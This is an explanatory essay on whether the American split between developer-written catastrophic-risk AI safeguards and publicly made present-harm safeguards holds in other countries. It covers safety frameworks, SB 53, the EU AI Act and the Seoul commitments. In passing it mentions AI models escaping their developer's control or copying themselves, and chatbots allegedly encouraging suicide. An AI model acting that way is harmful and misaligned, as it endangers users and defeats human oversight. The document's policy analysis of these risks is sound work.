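# Is the split between who makes catastrophic-risk and present-harm AI safeguards peculiar to the United States?

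## The American pattern and how to tell who produced a safeguard

AI safeguards are the tests, rules and limits that keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. In the United States, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, wrote the first detailed safeguards against catastrophe in 2023 and 2024. These were procedures for finding out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or act beyond its developer's control. Legislatures, agencies and courts had by then worked for several years on harms that AI was already causing, and they made most of the safeguards against those harms. That work continues. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) counted 13 state legislatures that enacted or substantially updated AI laws, including laws on companion chatbots and deepfakes, between two of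 its spring newsletters.

This split between developers and public bodies may be specific to the United States, or it may be general. Finding out requires definitions that fit the European Union and China as well as California, and care over what it means to "produce" a safeguard.

### Catastrophic risk and present harm

A catastrophic-risk safeguard is a measure against rare harms of very large scale, though the threshold is a matter of choice. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set it at "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a statute on large frontier developers, sets a far lower one of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving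 expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A present-harm safeguard is a measure against harms that are already occurring, such as discriminatory hiring tools, sexual deepfakes or chatbots that endanger children. Developers also work on these safeguards. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic left misinformation, bias and toxicity to other teams and documents inside the company. The split therefore concerns who produced the main safeguards of each kind, and does not imply that companies care only about catastrophic risk.

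Cyber misuse fits the definitions of both catastrophic risk and present harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2023) grades a model's cyber risk on four levels. At "medium", the model makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. At "critical", it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, in all software, without human help, and OpenAI says it worries about an attack on military or industrial systems. The medium level describes ordinary criminals robbing people faster, which is a present harm, while the critical level describes a catastrophe. A single filter that blocks attack code works against both. In practice, a cyber measure can be sorted by what triggers it. It belongs with catastrophic risk if it applies once a model reaches some level of capability or damage passes some very high mark, and with present harm if it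 applies when somebody defrauds a pensioner or breaks into a clinic's network.

The line between catastrophic risk and present harm can also move. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy. In a later revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the company's rules on model behaviour and political campaigning.

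### The four jobs

"Producing" a safeguard covers four jobs: writing its content, making it obligatory, testing whether anyone meets it, and enforcing it. One body can do all four, but usually several share them. Anthropic's policy is a good example because its status changed while its subject stayed the same.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Each level paired a set of capabilities with a set of precautions. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at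 half of the tasks in a test of whether it could survive and copy itself unaided. Level 3 called for security strong enough to keep criminal groups from stealing the model, and for experts to try to misuse it before release. Anthropic would pause if capabilities advanced faster than precautions.

Anthropic did the first job, writing the policy, but not alone. It credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, also advised on the text. Nobody did the second job in 2023. The policy bound Anthropic only as far as the company chose, and the company could rewrite the terms. It did so in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, records that the new version dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any of the precautions already in place. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its capability thresholds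 had proved ambiguous and it could not meet some of the higher requirements without other companies and governments.

California took on the second job in September 2025. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, which its preamble notes the major developers had already been doing voluntarily. The statute lists what a framework must discuss, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but lets the company set the thresholds. Testing, the third job, also stays with the developer, which must describe how it uses outside assessors. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce the law, for up to $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

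So the developer does the writing and testing, the legislature requires it, and a state official enforces the requirement. Whether industry or government produced this safeguard therefore has no single answer. Anthropic now keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as still voluntary. The document that California can enforce is therefore presumably derived from the 2023 text, and Anthropic remains free to promise more, or something different, in the voluntary policy.

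### Hard and soft law, model and application

Hard law creates enforceable duties, while soft law consists of guidance, standards and codes that create none by themselves. A safety framework starts out as soft law and can become enforceable when a statute refers to it. Government agencies can also issue soft law. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

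The other distinction is whether a rule applies at the model layer, meaning the AI model as its developer trains it, or at the application layer, meaning the products and uses that others build on it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses severe risks "at the model level". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts California's law on the development of frontier models with a Colorado act on high-risk systems and their deployment. American catastrophic-risk safeguards mostly sit at the model layer and present-harm safeguards at the application layer, but the definitions don't require this. For example, a ban on child abuse imagery in training data would be a present-harm safeguard at the model layer.

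### The record from 2019 to 2024

On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published its first safety framework and Colorado's governor signed the first broad state law on AI discrimination. The two texts hardly overlap. Together with the main measures around them, they show the American pattern.

| Date | Measure | Aimed at | Who wrote it | Who made it obligatory | Who tests | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
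| Aug 2019 | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Present harm | Legislature | Legislature, from 2020 | Nobody | The act names no one |
| Dec 2021 | New York City's hiring-audit law | Present harm | City council and a city agency | City council | Independent auditors | City agency, from July 2023 |
| Jul 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Both | White House and companies | Nobody | Companies, with some outside experts | Nobody |
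| Aug 2023 | Settlement with iTutorGroup over age discrimination | Present harm | Congress, in a 1967 statute | Congress | Federal employment agency, by investigation | The same agency, in court |
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophe | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Oct 2023 | Executive order on AI, repealed Jan 2025 | Both | President and agencies | President | Developers, reporting to government | Commerce Department, for the reporting duty |
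| Dec 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Catastrophe | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Dec 2023 | Order against Rite Aid over facial recognition | Present harm | Federal Trade Commission | The commission and a court, under older law | Rite Aid, on terms in the order | Federal Trade Commission |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Catastrophe | Google DeepMind | Nobody | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
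| May 2024 | Colorado's AI act | Present harm | Legislature | Legislature, with a later start date | Companies that use the systems | Attorney General |
| Jul 2024 | Ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* | Present harm | Congress, in older statutes | Congress | The parties, through evidence | Job applicants, in court |
| Aug 2024 | Illinois amendment on AI in employment | Present harm | Legislature | Legislature, from 2026 | Nobody in advance | State human rights bodies and courts |
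| Sep 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Legislature | Nobody: the governor vetoed it | – | – |

The White House commitments come closest to joint authorship. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in July 2023, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's September fact sheet (2023) announced eight more. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that the promised testing covered biological and cyber dangers together with "societal risks", so the commitments cover both sides of the split. They also had no enforcement mechanism, and the Washington Times (2023) observed at the time that their success depended on the companies' willingness to follow through.

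The July commitments did influence the frameworks that followed. OpenAI described its framework of December 2023 as one way of meeting them, and Anthropic wrote that its precautions for current models overlapped substantially with them. But the operative content still came from the companies. OpenAI's framework allowed the release only of models whose risk, after mitigation, scored "medium" or below, and further development only of those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI's staff defined the scores and its leadership applied them. Google DeepMind chose "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* as a response to risks beyond those of present-day models. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two. It has an interest in saying so, but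 OpenAI did acknowledge other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies in its framework and urge the industry to adopt similar ones.

The 2023 executive order does not fit the split well. President Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the Commerce Department, and to direct agencies to act against discrimination. The trade magazine Machine Design described its focus as national security and discrimination. For about fifteen months, then, a public body did part of the second job on catastrophic risk by requiring companies to disclose their tests, though not to pass them. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's legislature had meanwhile tried to go further. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes SB 1047 as a regulatory framework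 for preventing catastrophic harms from frontier models, and SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047, as much narrower. Public bodies had thus tried to produce catastrophic-risk safeguards, but by early 2025 no general American law of that kind was in force.

Public bodies wrote binding rules on present harms from the start, though some required little. The Illinois act of 2019 requires employers who use AI to judge video interviews to tell applicants, explain the system and get consent. Under New York City's law, an auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that a hiring tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool picks 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The employer has to publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Colorado's act goes further and requires developers and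 users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Agencies and courts needed no new statute because they used inherited mandates, legal powers that they held before AI and now apply to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission charged that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled for $365,000. The Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let job applicants proceed with claims against the maker of screening software, not only the employers who bought it.

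The record supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Developers wrote the catastrophic-risk safeguards that took effect, and in most cases nobody outside the company imposed, tested or enforced them. Public bodies wrote, imposed and enforced the present-harm safeguards but left much of the testing to private parties, namely auditors in New York and users of the systems in Colorado.

### What counts of documents can show

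The table is a selection, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is. Researchers have tried to measure the whole field. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) work from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and policies that deal directly with AI. According to CSET, in the pilot they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then had the best model rate over 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the work was extended to more than 1,000. The ratings cover 24 kinds of risk.

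The most widely covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Neither weapons nor discrimination is on either list, so the top and bottom of the ranking are a weak test of the split. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the model tends to give too much credit to documents that only use governance language.

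*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 federal documents in the archive with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It counts how many mention each risk and how many set out governance measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
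|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI models | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |

The figure for cyberattacks and weapons is either 112 or 160, because the descriptions of that category and the fraud category seem to be swapped in the study's appendix.

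These numbers don't rule out the split, even though federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, 18 per cent against 13. The collection mixes enacted measures with proposals, and a bill that dies in committee does none of the four jobs. It also leaves out the developers' frameworks and most of the present-harm record. A federal count excludes state and city laws, and an archive of AI documents excludes general statutes such as the 1967 act behind the iTutorGroup case. Hung and colleagues say plainly that they measure how much attention documents give a topic, and federal documents can mention catastrophic risk often even if developers in San Francisco write the safeguards against it.

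*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) is a smaller study with more direct evidence about who produces safeguards. It scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. The average was 0.64, and the companies' own policies covered frontier risks most strongly. That agrees with the table, although it rests on one person's scores and a short list.

None of this can settle how the United States compares with other countries. Most of the archive is American, and most of that is federal. *Introducing AGORA* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes the archive's coverage at launch as especially thorough for US federal law from 2020 to 2023. A low count for Japan or Brazil would therefore reflect what the archivists had gathered so far, mostly in English, and might be a poor measure of what those governments had enacted. The counts also depend on how legislation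 is divided. One section of a flood-forecasting act, on fellowships for hydrologists, counts as much as a major executive order, so a country that legislates in one long statute would appear to have done less than one that legislates in hundreds of fragments. A country whose regulators rely on mandates they already had would appear to have done even less.

More foreign documents would fix some of that, but they would not show who did which job. A document gets the same score for "dangerous capabilities" whether a ministry or a company wrote the thresholds, and whether or not anyone can be fined for missing them. Finding out who did each job requires examining each country's main instruments job by job.

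## Three explanations of the split and what each predicts abroad

Three explanations of the American split make different predictions that a job-by-job comparison of countries can check. If the split comes from American law and politics, it should be missing elsewhere. If it comes from what developers know about their own models, it should appear wherever companies build frontier models. If it comes from the powers that regulators already held when AI arrived, it should vary with each country's regulators. All three explanations predict that public bodies should produce most present-harm safeguards in a country with working regulators, so evidence about catastrophic-risk safeguards is more useful for distinguishing between them.

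### American law and politics

This explanation combines the work of two scholars, neither of whom set out to explain the split. Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "adversarial legalism" for the American habit of making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through lawyer-dominated litigation. *American Adversarialism* (Kritzer 2004), a review of Kagan's book, traces the argument to a tension in what Americans want from government. They expect it to protect them from serious harm and injustice, but they distrust concentrated power and have divided it among Congress, the states, agencies and courts. Interest groups can block a measure at many points. Where the legislature and the national bureaucracy are too weak to meet the demand for protection, people go to court.

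Present harms suit such a system because a job applicant rejected by software has an injury, a defendant and a decades-old statute to sue under. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and other companies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies. Nobody can sue over an AI-aided epidemic that has not happened, and if one did happen, the damages might exceed what the developer could pay. Prevention therefore requires a statute, and a divided Congress did not pass one. State legislatures were more active, but mostly on harms their voters could already see.

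Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, provides the part of this explanation that concerns developers. Her book *Digital Empires* (2023) contrasts a market-driven American model of digital regulation with a rights-driven European one and a state-driven Chinese one. A government that trusts markets will tend to let companies set their own rules until somebody shows a harm, and nobody could yet show a catastrophic harm from AI.

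Kritzer found Kagan's account of the causes unsatisfying. Canada and Germany also divide power between levels of government, and trust in government was only 30 per cent in France in a 2002 survey. He suggested that faith in law itself may set Americans apart. Others think the difference is shrinking. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen, in The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Comparativist* (2013), argued that European integration has opened markets and fragmented political power, which both push EU policymakers towards a milder version of adversarial legalism that he calls "Eurolegalism". The legal historian Lawrence Friedman argued more broadly, in *The Same Only Different*, that common economic and cultural forces push the legal systems of developed countries in parallel directions.

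Kagan had answered the convergence argument in *American and European Ways of Law*. He listed six American features he thought unlikely to emerge in Europe, including politically minded courts with strong remedies and tort law uniquely threatening to defendants. This reply seems adequate for present harms, since even Kelemen expects the European variant to stay more muted.

The debate is about courts, though, and doesn't explain why American developers rather than legislators chose the thresholds for catastrophe. Kagan's account can explain why SB 1047, California's stronger bill, failed, since a governor's veto is exactly the kind of blocking point he describes. It works less well for SB 53, because divided government can explain the lack of a general statute but not why legislators who did pass one let each company set its own thresholds.

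If this explanation is right, the split should be weak or absent in the EU, China and the United Kingdom. Officials in Brussels and Beijing would write catastrophic-risk rules themselves, as they write other digital rules, and a British government with a parliamentary majority would be able to do so when it wanted. Private lawsuits would matter less in all three than in the United States.

### Expertise and access

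The case for expertise rests on the access and skill needed to test for catastrophic risk. To learn whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, testers need the model, preferably before release, and people skilled at getting its best performance out of it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research non-profit METR, found that the early frameworks provided for such evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. For most of that time, only the developer has the model. Discrimination is easier to detect from outside. New York's auditors, for example, can work from a hiring tool's selection figures without examining the software.

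Developers make a version of this argument themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that frontier frameworks emerged because conventional risk management may be inadequate for some risks. Its members gain from being the authors of their own rules, but regulatory theory gives independent support. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished three ways to regulate a firm:

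- Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods.
- Performance-based rules prescribe results.
- Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

If government can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Where neither holds, firms' information advantage is greatest, and the best choice may be to require them to plan. Coglianese and Lazer were writing about food, chemicals and pollution, but frontier AI fits this last case well, because nobody can measure a catastrophe that has been avoided and the technology changes within months. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and few legislatures could amend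 a statute that often.

The theory also explains why the state would step in afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms usually know better than government how to reach a public goal but lack the motive to pay for it or to reveal what they know. So the expertise explanation predicts that developers write the content everywhere and states later ratify it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best international test. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, with 16 companies as signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it would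 stay below them. If no precaution could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The content thus passed from three companies to two governments, and then to companies in other countries, which is the order the expertise explanation predicts.

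Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the 20 have published. Sorted by headquarters, the list looks like this:

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a safety framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
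| China | 3 | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | – |
| France | 1 | – | Mistral AI |

METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices as a framework for severe risks. No signatory has its headquarters in Britain, although Google's framework comes from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. METR's list is undated, but the Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai).

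Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine others. The expertise explanation does not easily account for this gap, because Chinese and French developers also know their own models and made the same promise. Companies behind the frontier may have fewer dangerous capabilities to look for, but that does not seem to explain the gap either. Cohere, Naver and G42 published frameworks without leading the field, while the Future of Life Institute counts Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral among nine leading companies and found a full framework at none of them. The institute also criticises the three Chinese companies for deferring entirely to government guidance. A company that expects the state to set the rules has less reason to write its own, so law and politics may be part of the explanation. With only 20 signatories, and only one from some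 countries, the count suggests a national difference but does not establish it.

The contents of the frameworks also cast doubt on the special-knowledge explanation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. If developers write the frameworks because they have special knowledge, we would expect the frameworks to be strong on risk analysis. But a framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would score only 39 per cent on analysis and evaluation, compared with 75 per cent on governance, where other industries offer models to copy.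 The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may know much more than it publishes. Still, a well-briefed civil servant could have drafted documents with this little substance.

Outsiders did contribute. A non-profit's evaluation team advised on Anthropic's policy, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that, before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked developers to publish their safety policies. Around the time of that summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's new safety institute test models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A government can hire experts, but without the legal power to demand access to a model,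 it depends on the developer's consent. The explanation therefore seems stronger when it rests on access than when it rests on knowledge, and a statute could change who has access.

### Inherited mandates

Regulators extend duties most easily to firms and harms they already supervise. When hiring software turned out to discriminate, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already had investigators, a statute and decades of cases. No agency had a comparable responsibility for overseeing the training of general-purpose models. On this account, the split arises because government had assigned responsibility for present harms before AI became an issue, but had not done so for catastrophic ones.

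This explanation, too, has to be put together from several sources, the oldest of which help show why an existing supervisor matters. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that each company write its own rules on corporate conduct. Once the government ratified them, breaking them would be an offence. An internal compliance group would monitor the company and report managers who ignored it. Braithwaite found partial versions of the system already at work in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals, which all have their own regulators. The system needs such a regulator to ratify the rules. He later revised the article for *Responsive Regulation*, a book he wrote with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. They argued for combining persuasion with sanctions, and observed that American business regulation is often ineffective although its tone is more adversarial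 than in other countries.

In Coglianese and Lazer's food-safety case, an agency extended its mandate step by step. American law already placed Department of Agriculture inspectors in meat plants, where they checked carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the department required the plants to write plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant identifies the stages at which it can control contamination, sets a limit for each stage, monitors it, and corrects the process when a reading breaches the limit. The inspectors can examine the records and take samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance, and the plant chooses its own limits. SB 53 works in much the same way. One large difference is that the Department of Agriculture had been inspecting meat since the early twentieth century, whereas California's Attorney General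 had never inspected an AI developer.

Franklin's scoring study comes closest to stating the explanation for AI. He concluded that governance "follows institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". He chose 21 instruments, ranging from the EU AI Act to company frameworks and international declarations, for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI. An instrument scored 0 on a risk it did not mention, 1 if it mentioned the risk without operative provisions, 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommendations, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed them. Franklin then grouped the 29 risks into eight categories. Of the combinations of instrument and category, 58 per cent scored 0, 30 per cent scored 1, 10 per cent scored 2 and 2 per cent scored 3.

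| Risk category | Average score, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Franklin attributes the ranking to the tools that authors already had. Developers run safety evaluations anyway, so their frameworks cover alignment. A response to job losses would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, and few instruments require that. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on both alignment and security, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5 respectively. On economic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework scored 0. Franklin also cites commercial interest, since a company is unlikely to write binding rules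 about its own market concentration.

These results support the inherited-mandate explanation less than Franklin's conclusion might suggest. The capability behind the highest scores belongs largely to developers, which fits the expertise explanation just as well. Most countries have labour ministries, yet the risks closest to their work scored among the lowest. The choice of instruments also skews the result, because it favours relevance to frontier AI and leaves out the general civil-rights and consumer statutes through which an inherited mandate operates. Franklin also reports that no voluntary framework scored 3 on any risk, but a score of 3 requires enforcement, so that finding mostly reflects how the scale is defined. Franklin acknowledges that a four-point scale cannot separate a good provision from a bad one, and has published the scores and reasoning for others to challenge.

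The regulation of chemical accidents is a more direct objection. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, to issue rules against chemical disasters. As Coglianese and Lazer recount, the agency did so in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency added rules to protect the surrounding public in 1996. Both agencies, then about two decades old, took on a catastrophic risk, required companies to write safety plans, and kept responsibility for inspections.

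But both agencies already had authority over chemical plants, they could list the dangerous substances, and the disaster had happened. The explanation survives in a narrower form, in which catastrophic risk goes to the industry's existing regulator if it has one. Even this form is hard to reconcile with an event in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national-security grounds. Export controls were not designed for AI safety, yet the department applied them to a frontier model within days of its release. An old mandate can evidently cover catastrophe if its wording is broad enough. That makes the explanation more plausible but also harder to refute, because one can nearly always find an old power after the event and call it the cause.

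This explanation can be tested only if we specify in advance which powers regulators in each place had. European authorities for data protection and product safety had broad mandates over present harms but none over general-purpose models as such, so the explanation predicts that the EU would need a new body for catastrophic risk. It predicts the same for Britain, with its sector regulators. China's internet regulator already supervised the companies that now develop models, so it should have been able to regulate the models themselves more extensively than its counterparts elsewhere.

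### Predictions and cruxes

The table sets out the predictions for catastrophic-risk safeguards.

| Place | Explanation | Writing | Making obligatory | Testing | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | American law and politics | EU officials and legislators | EU statute | Public body or assessors under its rules | Public regulator |
| EU | Expertise and access | Developers, whose text officials adapt | EU statute, after companies have frameworks | Developers | Public regulator, against developers' own thresholds |
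| EU | Inherited mandates | Developers, until a new body exists | EU statute that also creates the body | Developers at first, then the new body | The new body, later than for present harms |
| China | American law and politics | The state | The state | The state | The state |
| China | Expertise and access | Developers, with state standards following | The state, afterwards | Developers | The state, against developers' own thresholds |
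| China | Inherited mandates | The internet regulator, as far as its powers reach | The same regulator | Developers, reporting to the regulator | The same regulator |
| UK | American law and politics | Ministers and Parliament | Parliament | Public body | Public regulator |
| UK | Expertise and access | Developers | Parliament, afterwards | Developers, and government where they grant access | Public regulator, once a statute exists |
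| UK | Inherited mandates | Developers, until a new body exists | Nobody, until Parliament gives that body powers | The new body, by agreement | Nobody, for the same reason |

The writing column is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. If officials in Brussels and Beijing chose the thresholds themselves, that counts against the expertise explanation. If developers chose them there too, the split is not especially American. The enforcement column helps little, because once a law exists, the state nearly always enforces it.

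How we interpret the results will depend on what counts as making a safeguard. In *Management-Based Regulation*, an earlier version of their paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) wrote that management-based regulation moves policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated firm. By that standard, developers still make California's safeguards after SB 53. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash instead describe government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite's 1982 article likewise gave the state a central role in setting norms.

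Actual laws fall at different points between these descriptions. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less but, as Coglianese and Lazer note, does not require them to follow it. California requires AI developers to follow their frameworks, but the state does not approve them. Under Braithwaite's scheme, government would have to ratify the rules first. The EU's Code of Practice, which Stelling and colleagues describe as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, asks for frameworks that meet specified criteria. A public body can reasonably be called a co-author of a company's threshold if it can reject that threshold and insist on another, but if it can only check that a threshold exists, the company is still the author.

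It also matters whether a non-binding framework counts as a safeguard. If it does, the Seoul signatories produced safeguards in four countries, and the split already extends beyond the United States. If it doesn't, American developers had produced no catastrophic-risk safeguards before SB 53, and the original pattern was only a gap in the law. Recent conduct gives some reason not to count these frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as dangerous thresholds approach. But excluding the frameworks entirely would go too far, because the same companies spend money on tests, and delay releases because of them, that no law required when they began.

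Whether testing counts as a safeguard is a similar problem, and the answer affects Britain most. A government institute that examines models before release, finds weaknesses and gets developers to fix them has reduced the risk, even if no rule required developers to cooperate. If testing counts, that government is a producer of safeguards. A country that tests models well could still appear to have done nothing about catastrophic risk if only written, binding rules count.

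## Who wrote the European Union's rules on systemic risk

The European Union has a binding law on the most capable AI models, the AI Act, and a long public record of who drafted the detail under it. It is therefore a good place to test whether having a statute means that the state writes the safeguards. In the Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

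### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that regulated AI by its intended use. It classed software for ranking job applicants as high-risk because employers would use it to decide who got work. A model that can write poems, code and job adverts has no single intended use, and the proposal contained no rules for it. The Council, which represents the member governments, added general-purpose AI systems to its version in December 2022. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 went further, requiring developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

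Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy three months later. The Parliament had therefore voted to require managing the risks of general-purpose models before developers had their safety frameworks. That order counts against the simplest version of the expertise explanation, in which states only ratify what companies have already written. But the Parliament's version set no capability thresholds like those in Anthropic's policy.

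France, Germany and Italy then tried to remove the duty. In a joint paper of November 2023, the three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without sanctions. France had a promising developer in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. In December 2023 negotiators reached a compromise under which the Act would impose binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable ones, and codes of practice would supply the detail. Reluctance to bind developers is evidently not peculiar to the United States, though the European institutions differed in passing a statute despite it.

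### Which models the Act covers and what it requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the products that others build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

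The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

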